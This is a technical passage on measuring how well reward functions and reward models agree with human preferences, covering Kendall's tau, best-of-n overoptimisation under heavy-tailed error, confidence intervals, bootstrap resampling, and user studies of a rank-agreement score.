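The simplest model of error shows this. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise is equally large for good and bad outputs. When best-of-n or training raises the score, only part of the increase is real. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, give that part as σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ²), where σ_r is the standard deviation of the true reward and σ that of the noise. They relate it to pairwise accuracy numerically, but there is an exact formula:

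real share of the increase = sin²(πτ/2).

With a tau of 0.5, half of any increase in score is real, and with a tau of 0.8, 90% is. Plain tau contains all the information in this case.

The picture changes when the noise is larger for bad outputs. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions with right and wrong answers, and treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let the scores of correct answers be normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers normal with μ_w and σ_w. The chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one is

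Φ((μ_c − μ_w) / √(σ_c² + σ_w²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This pairwise accuracy depends mainly on the gap between the means. The contest between the two highest scores depends increasingly on the standard deviations, because the maximum of n normal draws lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean.

As an example, suppose half of all answers are correct, with scores that average 2 and have a standard deviation of 0.5. The scores of wrong answers average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1.5. Pairwise accuracy is then Φ(2/√2.5), or 90%. A score of 3 is two standard deviations above the mean for both groups, so only half of the answers that score above 3 are correct. Above 3.5 the share is 12%, and above 4 it is less than 1%. Best-of-n gives these results:

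| n | Chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 8 | 80% |
| 64 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2% |

Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point by setting the two expected maxima equal:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

Here n* is e², or about 7, close to where the success rate peaks. Beyond that point, sampling more answers turns up more wrong ones with extremely high scores. A reward check on 50 answers would probably miss the problem, since only about one of them would score above 3.

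Gui and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. If the true reward is bounded and the error is normal and independent of it, best-of-n never gets worse as n grows. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, it levels off. With very heavy-tailed errors, such as Student's t, it eventually falls back to the average of a random pick. If normal errors are largest for the worst outputs, best-of-n can do even worse than a random pick. In one simulation where this kind of error made best-of-n deteriorate, pairwise accuracy was still 0.83.

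### How common are bad tails?

Yano and colleagues looked for the dangerous pattern in real data. They used six highly rated reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or programming problem with a language model. Correct answers had the higher average score, but wrong answers often had the larger variance, the combination that leads to a turning point. However, the variance over all answers is only indirect evidence about the very highest scores, because real scores need not follow a normal curve at that extreme.

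Gui and colleagues found fewer failures among 13 reward models tested on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers contained fewer correct ones than a random eighth would. All six were on the same programming task. Eurus-RM-7B did best at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B did best with no selection and had lost 16.5 and 17.1 points, respectively, by n = 32.

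The two findings are compatible, because a pool of 32 answers can't show what happens at n = 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change the result of best-of-n by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the range of true rewards. A fault in the top 0.1% can therefore lower the result by at most about 3% of the range at n = 32, but by up to about 63% at n = 1,000.

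They also tested whether looking only at the top gives a better warning than looking at the whole list. Using half of the data, they measured how much better than average the four top-scoring answers out of 32 were, and chose a limit on n. They then checked on the other half whether the limit helped, and it clearly did in nine of 130 tests. The measure of the top predicted these cases with an AUC of 0.983, meaning that 98.3% of the time it gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the limit helped than to one where it didn't. Ordinary rank accuracy had an AUC of 0.972, a difference within the margin of error. In theory, a reward model can have a good average and a bad top, but the ones with bad tops in this dataset mostly had poor averages too.

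### Predicting the results of training

Wen and colleagues compared statistics by how well they predict policy regret. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Each model then served as the true reward for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of a true and a checked reward. For each pair, they optimised a language model for the checked reward and measured how much of the possible gain in true reward it achieved. They optimised with best-of-n at n = 1,280 and with PPO, a policy gradient method, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

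Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set of answer pairs, correlated with this result for both best-of-n (Spearman 0.75) and PPO (0.61). Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

Wen and colleagues next sampled five responses per prompt and computed several statistics on them. The table gives each statistic's Spearman correlation with the result of optimisation and its spread over 64 resampled test sets.

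| Statistic | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.664 ± 0.015 | 0.680 ± 0.019 |
| Pearson correlation of the scores | 0.663 ± 0.012 | 0.685 ± 0.016 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Chatterjee's ξ | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |
| NDCG | 0.655 ± 0.032 | 0.658 ± 0.039 |
| 1/(true rank of the top-scoring response) | 0.650 ± 0.018 | 0.675 ± 0.022 |
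| True reward of the top-scoring response | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 ± 0.016 | 0.063 |
| Pairwise accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |

NDCG and the two measures of the top-scoring response give more weight to the top of the ranking, but none of them clearly beats tau. NDCG also varies about twice as much from one test set to another. NDCG's result is less certain than the rest because the formula in the paper's appendix divides by zero for one response in every list, so the actual calculation must have been different. Chatterjee's ξ, which sorts the responses by true reward and adds up the jumps in the other ranking, comes out highest by a small margin.

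The choice of examples mattered more than the choice of statistic. For best-of-n, simple accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs (0.75) predicted the result better than any statistic in the table. Wen and colleagues also sorted responses by true reward and built test sets from different parts of the list. Pairs of a high-ranked and a middle-ranked response were the best predictors for PPO, while pairs of a middle-ranked and a low-ranked response were better for best-of-n. They suggest that PPO optimises more aggressively, so agreement on the best responses matters more for it.

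The result for PPO fits the case for top-weighting, but the one for best-of-n is puzzling, since best-of-1,280 chooses from the extreme top of the scores. This is possibly because the ten reward models differed mainly in how many labels had been flipped at random. Every part of the list then reflects the same noise level, and the part that measures this level most precisely predicts best, even if best-of-n never picks a response from it. If so, we can't learn much from the experiment about reward functions like Reward 4, which have one specific fault at the top. In a further test, Wen and colleagues trained reward models on different amounts of data, and accuracy predicted the results considerably less well than it did for models of different sizes trained on the same data.

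More responses per prompt improved the predictions. With the total number of responses fixed, five responses to fewer prompts generally worked better than two responses to more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. When the researchers instead fixed the number of human comparisons and simulated mistakes in them, extra responses still helped for best-of-n but made little difference for PPO.

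Statistics for the top and for the whole list often lead to similar conclusions. *You Only Judge Once*, a 2026 paper on scoring several responses together, reports both for a set of reward models that judge answers about videos. IXC-2.5-Reward has a best-of-n accuracy of 48.7% and a tau of 0.491, while Skywork-VL-Reward has 46.7% and 0.499. These two models swap order between the measures, but the differences are small. MM-RLHF-Reward is well behind them on both measures, with 36.6% and 0.352.

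Shang and colleagues tested harm-aware accuracy by training four small language models with each of 13 public reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted improvement in the true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the published results give a Spearman correlation of about 0.14 for ordinary accuracy and 0.29 for the harm-aware version. For OLMo-2-1B-SFT, they give −0.21 and −0.18. With only 13 reward models, chance could easily produce differences of this size.

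These correlations are much lower than those Wen and colleagues found, partly because the 13 reward models were so alike. Their accuracy on the training prompts ranged only from 78% to 86%, and such small differences predict little. But the results also show that a statistic based only on rankings cannot predict opposite results for different language models from one fixed list, however it weights the items. For example, the reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward had the same accuracy, 83%, for every language model. Yet it produced the largest improvement of all 13 for OLMo-2-1B-SFT and the smallest for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and it made Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct much worse than before training.

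### Choosing weights for the use

For best-of-n, n itself determines the weights, so there is no need to choose between hyperbolic and quadratic ones. If the reward function ranks m recorded outputs, the output in place i wins a draw of n with probability

C(m − i, n − 1) / C(m, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Gui and colleagues use these probabilities to calculate best-of-n curves from a fixed pool. In a reward check, they give the chance that the agent ends up with each behaviour, and the stakeholder can judge that list directly. For n = 2 the calculation adds nothing to plain tau. For larger n the pool must contain at least n outputs, and preferably many more.

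If a reward function will be strongly optimised, adding high-scoring trajectories to the sample matters more than changing the weights. A policy trained hard on the reward function will find behaviour that scores higher than anything in an ordinary sample, and no weighting can make up for trajectories that nobody collected. Partly trained agents can supply some of them. The stakeholder can then rank the highest-scoring trajectories against each other and against ordinary ones, and an unweighted tau on these pairs measures agreement on the kind of behaviour that training will favour. If the check has to use an existing sample, the closest substitute is a steep weighting towards the top of the reward function's own ranking.

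For an agent that learns while it works, plain tau-a over the behaviours it is likely to try is a better choice than a top-weighted coefficient. Harm-aware accuracy is a useful addition once the agent's average return is known. It should be recalculated as the agent improves, because errors once above the average may now be below it.

Safety screening needs information about severity, and the easiest way to get it is to ask the stakeholder which behaviours are unacceptable. Every pair of an acceptable and an unacceptable behaviour then matters, wherever the two appear on either list. If only the crash is unacceptable, there are five such pairs. Reward 4 gets all five wrong, Reward 2 gets one wrong, Reward 3 ties three, and Rewards 1 and 5 get all five right. If scraping the wall is unacceptable too, there are eight pairs. Reward 2 now gets all eight right, while Reward 5 gets three wrong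 because it ranks the scraped wall second. These counts shouldn't be averaged with the rest of the list, since ordering the harmless drives well could then offset a dangerous error.

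## How many trajectories, and how wide the interval

Reward 1 has a tau of 0.87 on the six drives. If those six drives are the only behaviour that matters, the score is exact and needs no interval. Usually they are a sample, and a confidence interval describes how much the score might change if the comparison were repeated. Its width depends on whether the repeat would use new trajectories, new answers from the same stakeholder, or a different stakeholder.

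The easiest case is one person repeating the same judgments. Suppose that in each session they judge all 66 pairs among 12 trajectories separately, and each answer has an independent 10% chance of being a mistake. If the reward function has no ties, tau varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 2√(0.1 × 0.9/66) = 0.07, so about 95% of sessions give a score within 0.14 of the average.

For a claim about other people, the sample size is the number of people. The three stakeholders in the earlier example gave Reward 1 scores of 0.87, 0.60 and 0.87. Their mean is 0.78, and the usual t-interval for three observations extends 0.38 either side. More comparisons per person would hardly narrow that interval. In Muslimani and colleagues' 2026 paper, ratings of two simulated robots yielded averages of 9,900 and 5,700 comparisons per person, but came from only six or seven people.

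Most published methods deal with new trajectories from the same source, judged by the same person.

### Why 66 pairs are not 66 observations

The 12 trajectories form 66 pairs, and each pair shares a trajectory with 20 others. If one trajectory is a crash and the reward function ranks it first, that mistake reverses 11 pairs. A sample without a crash would have none of those reversals.

Hoeffding (1948), in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, worked out the consequences for what are now called U-statistics. A U-statistic averages some function over all groups of a fixed size in a sample. Tau is one: the groups are pairs, and the function is 1 for a concordant pair and −1 for a discordant one. As the derivation in Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 25* shows, two groups with no member in common have zero covariance, while overlapping groups add to the variance.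 For tau without ties, the variance is

(4(n − 2)ζ₁ + 2ζ₂) / (n(n − 1)).

Here ζ₂ is the variance of a single random pair, 1 − τ², and ζ₁ is the covariance of two pairs that share a trajectory. In a large sample, ζ₁ is the variance across trajectories of each trajectory's own tau, calculated only from the pairs that include it, so it is high when a few trajectories cause most of the errors. Hoeffding expressed the same dependence a year earlier, in *On the Distribution of the Rank Correlation Coefficient-Tau* (1947), through the probability that one of three items is concordant with both others.

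If the reward function orders trajectories at random, ζ₁ is 1/9 and ζ₂ is 1, and the variance becomes

2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)).

The variance for 12 trajectories is 0.049. If their 66 pairs were independent, it would be 1/66, or 0.015, so the 66 overlapping pairs contain about as much information as 20 independent ones.

*The Significance of Rank Correlations Where Parental Correlation Exists* (Daniels and Kendall, 1947) gives an upper limit of 2(1 − τ²)/n for the variance of the sample tau when the true tau is not zero. This is the variance from n/2 independent pairs, so twelve trajectories may estimate tau no more precisely than six independent pairs would.

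### Could the score be luck?

A permutation test compares the score with the scores of all possible orderings. In the first car example, the reward function reversed one of six pairs and scored 0.67. Of the 24 ways to order four items, one reverses no pairs and three reverse one, so a random ordering does at least as well with probability 4/24, or 17%. Rewards 1 and 2 also reverse one pair, but on six drives, so the probability is only 6/720, or 0.8%. For Rewards 4 and 5 it is 169/720, or 23%.

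With three trajectories, a perfect score has a 1/6 probability by chance, so the test cannot reach the customary 5% significance level. With four, only a perfect score reaches it. With six, tau must be at least 0.73, and with 12, about 0.39. For longer lists, dividing tau by the square root of the variance above gives an approximate test.

Ties change the distribution. Reward 3 puts two drives above the other four, and there are 15 ways to choose the two. Only Reward 3's choice scores that high, so the probability of matching it by chance is 1/15, or 7%. Reward 3 therefore fails the 5% test even though it makes no errors, because it has too few levels. *Cumulant Generating Function and Tail Probability Approximations for Kendall's Score* (Valz, McLeod and Thompson, 1994) derives approximations for the case where both rankings have ties. A program can also estimate the probability by shuffling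 the returns among the trajectories a few thousand times and recalculating the score each time, which works with missing comparisons too.

A tau well above chance doesn't show that a reward function is good enough to train on. The 12-trajectory version of Reward 4 ranks the crash first, yet its tau is 0.67, which fewer than one random ordering in 1,000 reaches. The test correctly shows that this reward function is related to the stakeholder's preferences, but an agent trained on it would still crash.

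### An interval for one score

The most convenient interval comes from Fieller, Hartley and Pearson's work in 1957. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, set it out as follows:

1. Apply the Fisher transform, z = ½ ln((1 + τ)/(1 − τ)), which stretches the scale near −1 and 1.
2. Take 0.437/(n − 4) as the variance of z, and compute z ± 1.96 × √(0.437/(n − 4)).
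3. Convert both limits back with τ = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1).

| Observed tau | 12 trajectories | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.15 to 0.65 | 0.03 to 0.53 | 0.12 to 0.46 | 0.18 to 0.42 |
| 0.60 | 0.23 to 0.82 | 0.39 to 0.75 | 0.46 to 0.71 | 0.51 to 0.68 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 to 0.89 | 0.60 to 0.85 | 0.65 to 0.82 | 0.69 to 0.80 |

With 12 trajectories, an observed 0.60 is compatible with a reward function that is mediocre and with one that is very good.

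Bonett and Wright also turned the calculation round, to find how many items give a 95% interval of a chosen total width:

| Expected tau | Width 0.3 | Width 0.2 | Width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 65 | 143 | 560 |
| 0.60 | 35 | 73 | 280 |
| 0.80 | 15 | 27 | 93 |

Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many trajectories. If the stakeholder's answers are consistent enough to sort by, the number of questions grows a little faster than the number of trajectories. Merge sort, which builds an ordering from pairwise comparisons, needs at most 33 questions for 12 trajectories, 94 for 25 and 384 for 73.

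The constant 0.437 assumes that tau is below 0.8 in absolute value and that the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, or would if each set were rescaled without changing its order. The normality assumption implies that errors are spread fairly smoothly over the trajectories, so a reward function with one specific fault violates it badly.

The normal-theory formula can badly understate the standard error, as the 12-trajectory version of Reward 4 shows. The crash has an individual tau of −1, and each of the other 11 trajectories has 0.82. Hoeffding's formula uses the variance of these values and gives a standard error of 0.30. If the same 11 reversals were spread as evenly as possible, it would give 0.10. The normal-theory formula gives 0.13 in both cases because it uses only tau and n. With the Fisher transform, the interval for this reward function is 0.33 to 0.85 using the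 normal-theory standard error and −0.26 to 0.95 using Hoeffding's.

The wider interval better reflects how much the score would vary between samples. If one trajectory in 12 from this source is a crash, 35% of samples of 12 contain no crashes, and the reward function scores 1. Another 38% contain one crash and give 0.67, and 19% contain two and give 0.39 (if the reward function orders the two crashes correctly).

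Long and Cliff (1997), in *Confidence intervals for Kendall's tau*, support estimating the variance from the sample. They drew 2,000 samples of 10, 50 and 200 items at each of four levels of true tau, from 0 to 0.71. An interval based on a sample estimate of this kind had the best power and the best coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the true value. According to Bonett and Wright, the same study found that the simpler formula works reasonably well for more than 10 items. But the study used transformed normal data, so it didn't test either method on anything like a misplaced crash. The simpler formula is better for planning because it needs no data, and the sample estimate is better for reporting.

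The Fisher transform is worth keeping with either. In simulations, *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) found good coverage overall, but when the true correlation was 0.8, the coverage of untransformed intervals differed from 95% in small samples, including for all the tied data. The transform improved these intervals. Cliff and Charlin extended Daniels and Kendall's variance formulas to tied data and derived large-sample variances for tau-b and Somers' D.

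### When every pair is separate

If no trajectory appears in more than one pair, and the trajectories are independent draws, the pairs are independent observations. The number of correct pairs then follows a binomial distribution. A tau of 0.60 corresponds to an accuracy of 80%, and its 95% margin for m pairs is about

2 × 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/m).

In the moon-landing study by Muslimani and colleagues, each participant saw 15 randomly chosen pairs of clips from the expert's 148. If no clip appeared twice, a tau of 0.60 would have a margin of error of about 0.13 with all 148 pairs and 0.40 with 15. A margin of 0.40 would put the upper limit at 1, so a Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, is preferable. For 12 correct pairs out of 15, the Wilson interval for tau runs from 0.10 to 0.86.

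Separate pairs use answers efficiently but need many trajectories. With 33 answers, the stakeholder could judge 33 separate pairs, which gives a margin of 0.27, or rank 12 trajectories, which gives an interval of 0.23 to 0.82. The two are about equally precise, but the separate pairs require 66 trajectories. Ranking makes more sense when trajectories are expensive to collect or slow to watch.

The binomial formula gives intervals that are far too narrow when pairs share trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues made 1,429 comparisons from only 56 recorded trajectories of a racing game. If a reward function agreed with 80% of those comparisons, the binomial interval for tau would be 0.56 to 0.64. The formula for 56 trajectories gives 0.47 to 0.70, which is about three times as wide.

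### Resampling trajectories

The bootstrap estimates the variation between samples by drawing new samples from the one at hand. For a rank statistic, it should draw trajectories and not pairs:

1. Draw n trajectories at random from the n in the sample, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Form all pairs of draws that the stakeholder has compared, leaving out any pair made of two copies of the same trajectory.
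3. Calculate the coefficient.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

Resampling the pairs instead would treat them as independent. For a tau of 0.60 on 12 trajectories, this would give a margin of ±0.19, compared with about ±0.30 from normal theory.

The self-pairs in step 2 matter because both sides tie them, although nobody ever compared a trajectory with itself. With 12 trajectories, an average of one pair of draws in 12 is a self-pair. Tau-a counts self-pairs in its divisor, so an average of 0.60 falls to 0.55. Tau-x treats them as agreement, which raises 0.60 to 0.63. Tau-b drops pairs that both sides tie, so self-pairs don't affect TAC. If an unfamiliar program resamples two identical lists without ties and returns any tau-a below 1, it counts self-pairs. *Resampling Procedures with Empirical Beta Copulas* (2019) tested a smoothed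 bootstrap for tau that avoids self-pairs by drawing new values from a continuous distribution.

Real ties are a separate difficulty. *Copula Modeling for Data with Ties* (2016) rounded one of two variables to create ties, then estimated the tau of the unrounded data with a bootstrap that preserved the ties. The intervals were valid for samples larger than 100 or a tau above 0.50, which leaves out small samples with weak agreement.

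Software exists for most of these coefficients. The R function *tau_ci* gives bootstrap intervals for tau-a, tau-b, gamma and Somers' D, with 1,000 resamples by default. Newson's *Efficient Calculation of Jackknife Confidence Intervals for Rank Statistics* describes a Stata package and a fast method for the jackknife, which leaves out one item at a time.

None of these methods gives a useful interval when the score is perfect. If a reward function orders every pair correctly, it also orders every resampled pair correctly, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 1. A kind of behaviour that makes up 22% of the source is missing from 5% of samples of 12 trajectories, and the reward function could be wrong about all of it without lowering the score.

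### Trajectories that come in groups

Trajectories from the same policy tend to resemble each other. If 12 trajectories come from three policies, the sample contains only three independent units, and the bootstrap should resample whole policies, keeping all their trajectories. The result will be very rough because three units provide little information. For language models, the unit is usually the prompt. In the data from Wen and colleagues, the five responses to a prompt make ten overlapping pairs, so an interval for the average should come from resampling prompts.

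When the design fixes how many trajectories come from each return band, the bootstrap should instead resample within bands. For example, Muslimani and colleagues (2025) drew four trajectories at random from each of the low, medium and high return bands. A new sample would again have four per band, so each bootstrap sample should too. The interval then applies to a source with equal shares of the three bands, even if the agents usually produce a different mix.

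Consecutive trajectories can be even more misleading. MathWorld cites a 2026 proof by Xie and Zhu about two independent random walks, sequences that move by a random amount at each step. The tau between their positions should be near zero, but its variance levels off at about 0.108 however long the walks are. That is a standard deviation of 0.33, while the usual formula gives 0.07 for 100 observations. With long enough walks, the ordinary test almost always gives a false positive. Clips cut from one long recording, or taken from successive stages of one training run, might drift in a similar way. Spacing them out or using several runs reduces the risk.

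### Comparing candidate rewards

Two reward functions tested on the same trajectories have correlated scores, because an unusual sample affects both. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap doesn't account for this. Suppose that on 25 trajectories, one reward function reverses 60 of the 300 pairs, and another reverses the same 60 and 30 more. Their taus are 0.60 and 0.40, and their intervals, 0.39 to 0.75 and 0.14 to 0.61, overlap widely. But the first is no worse on any pair, so its tau would be at least as high as the second's in every resample.

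To compare two candidate reward functions, a paired bootstrap scores both on each resampled set of trajectories and records the difference. The percentiles of these differences give the interval. Cliff and Charlin provide a formula for the covariance of two taus that share a variable, which here is the stakeholder's ordering. For several candidates, *Estimates of the Covariance Matrix of Vectors of U-Statistics* (Rublík, 2016) constructs joint confidence regions for a set of taus.

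Choosing the best of many candidates also inflates the winning score. A reward function that orders pairs at random has a 1.8% chance of getting at least 12 of 15 separate pairs right, which gives a tau of 0.60 or more. The best of 44 such functions has a 54% chance. Participants in the moon-landing study who received TAC feedback adjusted their weights 44 times on average. Their attempts were neither random nor independent, so this calculation doesn't estimate the inflation in that study, but tuning any reward function against its score carries the same risk. Scoring the final choice on trajectories that were kept aside during tuning avoids the problem.

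### Weighted statistics need more data

Published interval methods for weighted tau, AP correlation and RBO are scarce. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) has the closest method, which it uses to measure how stable the ranking of websites cited by AI search engines is over time. It computes a Spearman correlation weighted by each site's share of citations, and resamples the sites 1,000 times to get an interval. The same approach should work roughly for a weighted tau. However, a site keeps its citation share when it is resampled, while a trajectory's rank weight can change because copies of one trajectory may fill several of the top places. Keeping each trajectory's original weight avoids this, but treats the weights as known.

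Weights that favour the top make the score depend on fewer trajectories. With Vigna's additive weights, weighted tau is a weighted average of the trajectories' individual taus, where each trajectory's weight is 1/rank or 1/rank². The next table shows the standard deviation of several coefficients when the ordering is random and one list sets the weights.

| Coefficient | 12 trajectories | 50 trajectories |
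|---|---|---|
| Plain tau | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| AP correlation | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Hyperbolic weights | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Quadratic weights | 0.44 | 0.38 |

With hyperbolic weights, 12 trajectories are about as informative as eight are with plain tau, and 50 are about as informative as 17. With quadratic weights, the standard deviation never falls below 0.37, however many trajectories there are, because the first few always dominate.

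AP correlation is an exception under random ordering. The number of items above place i that belong there is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to i − 1, independently of the other places, which gives a variance of

(n − 1 + 2H) / (3(n − 1)²), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1).

For long lists, AP correlation has slightly lower variance than plain tau when the reward function ranks at chance. This advantage may not last when the reward function is better than chance, because its errors may then be concentrated near the top, where AP correlation gives pairs more weight. In a list of 12, the pairs that include the top trajectory have 27% of the weight in AP correlation and 17% in plain tau.

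The bootstrap is also unreliable for scores that depend heavily on one item. About a third of resamples of the six drives omit the crash, and in those resamples Reward 4 scores a perfect 1 under any of these weights. In the rest, a top-heavy score can be strongly negative, so the interval will be very wide. RBO has a further problem because it is defined for lists of distinct items, and resamples can contain copies. When a check covers many prompts or start states, we can compute one RBO for each and resample the prompts or states, which avoids copies within a list.

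### Are 12 trajectories enough?

Muslimani and colleagues (2025) suggest that a small, well-chosen set of trajectories can give reliable estimates of TAC. Their evidence comes from Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world in which an agent has to find food and water. They took 31 reward functions that people had written for an earlier study and added 23 more, some of them linear transformations of others. They scored all 54 on a small set of trajectories and again on 1,200, then computed Kendall's tau between the two lists of scores. They repeated this 50 times for each size of the small set.

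| Trajectories | Average correlation with the scores from 1,200 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.795 | 0.131 |
| 12 | 0.828 | 0.105 |
| 25 | 0.930 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.979 | 0.009 |
| 500 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

A correlation of 0.828 means that, ignoring ties, about 91% of pairs of reward functions had the same order with 12 trajectories as with 1,200. That is useful for sorting through a varied collection of candidates. It doesn't show that any single score is precise, because every score could be off by 0.2 without changing the order.

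A rough calculation shows how both can be true. If the scores and their errors are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.83 implies that the standard deviation of the errors is about 28% of that of the true scores. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, that of the errors would be 0.14, and a single score would have a margin of about 0.27, close to the normal-theory interval for 12 trajectories. If the candidates were instead versions of one reward function whose true scores had a standard deviation of only 0.1, independent errors of the same size would reduce the correlation to about 0.40, and 12 trajectories would put only 70% of pairs in the right order. The real figure would probably be higher, because similar reward functions tend to make the same errors on the same trajectories, but close candidates still need more data.

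The experiment was favourable in other ways. It used the number of steps the agent spent without hunger in place of the expert's preferences, so the ordering contained no human mistakes. The sampling also guaranteed a mixture of good and bad behaviour, and the start state and the locations of food and water were fixed. A task with rare disasters would probably need more trajectories, or a deliberate effort to include them.

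Even in this grid world, using 25 trajectories instead of 12 seems worth the extra work. The share of pairs of reward functions in the wrong order falls from about 9% to 3.5%, and the results vary only a third as much from one set of trajectories to another. The stakeholder has to give about 60 more answers to rank the larger set by merge sort.

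## What high scores have shown in practice

An agreement score helps you choose a reward function only if rewards that score well also produce agents that behave well. The direct evidence on this is mixed and comes mostly from TAC.

### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues ran the first user study in 2025, with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners and the Hungry-Thirsty grid world. The agent's task is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Each participant studied an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and then made 12 choices between two reward functions, four under each of three conditions. A choice was correct if agents trained on that reward did better than agents trained on the other, both at the end of training and over the whole of it.

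| What participants saw | Correct choices | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The two reward functions | 65% | 3.19 |
| The same, with TAC | 93% | 1.96 |
| The same, with TAC and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Without TAC, six of the 11 participants did no better than guessing. Participants also took roughly half as long with TAC, but that difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison excludes the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

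The test was easier than a real reward check. The study again used the number of steps without hunger in place of the expert's preferences, and it used the same number to determine which choices were correct, so the ranking and the result were closely linked. The two rewards in most pairs were also very unequal. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on one reward averaged fewer than two steps without hunger out of 200, while agents trained on the other averaged between 30 and 52. Only one pair had two workable rewards, so the study provides little evidence about choosing between good candidates.

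One of the failing rewards, which appeared in four pairs, seems to rank the best behaviour correctly. Its weights are −0.05, 0.2, 1 and 1. They apparently apply, in order, to steps spent hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The best policy avoids hunger for about 96 of 200 steps, which earns at least about 91 points without discounting (96 − 104 × 0.05). An agent that never eats can earn at most 40 (200 × 0.2). Yet agents trained on this reward averaged 1.6 steps without hunger, probably because drinking raises the reward immediately and the food is several steps away.

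The fault is lower in the ranking. A clumsy agent that avoids hunger for 20 steps and spends the rest hungry and thirsty earns 11 points, far fewer than an agent that stays at the water. A statistic computed only from the top of the list could have missed this.

Eight participants preferred TAC with the plot, and one explained that the plot showed exactly which trajectories were misaligned. Two liked TAC without the plot least because a single number gave them too little detail.

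### Tuning the weights by hand

In 2026, Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing. This time one of the researchers supplied the preferences, judging the clips by eye. Every participant could see the returns of both clips in each pair, and six also saw TAC, so the study tested the value of summarising information that everyone already had.

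The researchers trained agents on each participant's final reward and measured how often they landed with at least one leg on the pad. The average success rate was 63% with TAC and 20% without it. Participants with TAC also reported a 30% lower workload. The difference in success had a one-sided p-value of 0.042, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The groups had only six and five participants, so one more success in the smaller group would have changed the result considerably.

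The individual results are more informative than the averages:

| TAC of the final reward | Participant saw TAC | Landing success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | yes | 99% |
| 0.76 | yes | 100% |
| 0.75 | yes | 60% |
| 0.73 | yes | 17% |
| 0.68 | no | 0% |
| 0.64 | no | 99% |
| 0.62 | yes | 100% |
| 0.61 | no | 0% |
| 0.42 | yes | 0% |
| 0.41 | no | 0% |
| 0.24 | no | 0% |

Across these 11 rewards, the tau-b between TAC and success rate is 0.51. All three rewards with a TAC below 0.6 failed completely. Of those between 0.6 and 0.7, half succeeded almost every time and half never did. In this small sample, low scores predicted failure more reliably than moderately high scores predicted success.

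The reward with a TAC of 0.73 gave points only for a safe landing, and its other seven weights were zero. Like Reward 3 in the six-drive example, it must leave many pairs tied. If it reversed no pairs, a TAC of 0.73 means it ordered only about 53% of them, and its tau-a would be 0.53. TAC's lenient treatment of ties may have made this reward look better than it was.

The game's default reward also has a TAC of only 0.62, yet agents trained on it landed on the pad every time. This may be because the expert also compared failures with each other, preferring a quick crash to hovering before an inevitable one. An agent can still learn to land from a reward that misorders such pairs.

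### Training a reward to maximise the score

Tuning by hand was slow even with TAC, so Muslimani and colleagues automated it with Soft-TAC, the smooth version of the coefficient. They compared Soft-TAC with cross-entropy, the standard loss for learning rewards from preferences, in four environments: Lunar Lander; Reacher, in which a robot arm moves to a target; Hopper, in which a one-legged robot hops forward; and the racing game Gran Turismo 7.

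| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Existing reward | p-value, Soft-TAC against cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landing success | 70% | 50% | 100% | 0.29 |
| Reacher, final return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 | 0.055 |
| Hopper, final return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 | 0.40 |
| Gran Turismo, lap time in fast driving | 270.7 s | 277.7 s | 276.0 s | 0.003 |
| Gran Turismo, times off the track in aggressive driving | 7.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.002 |
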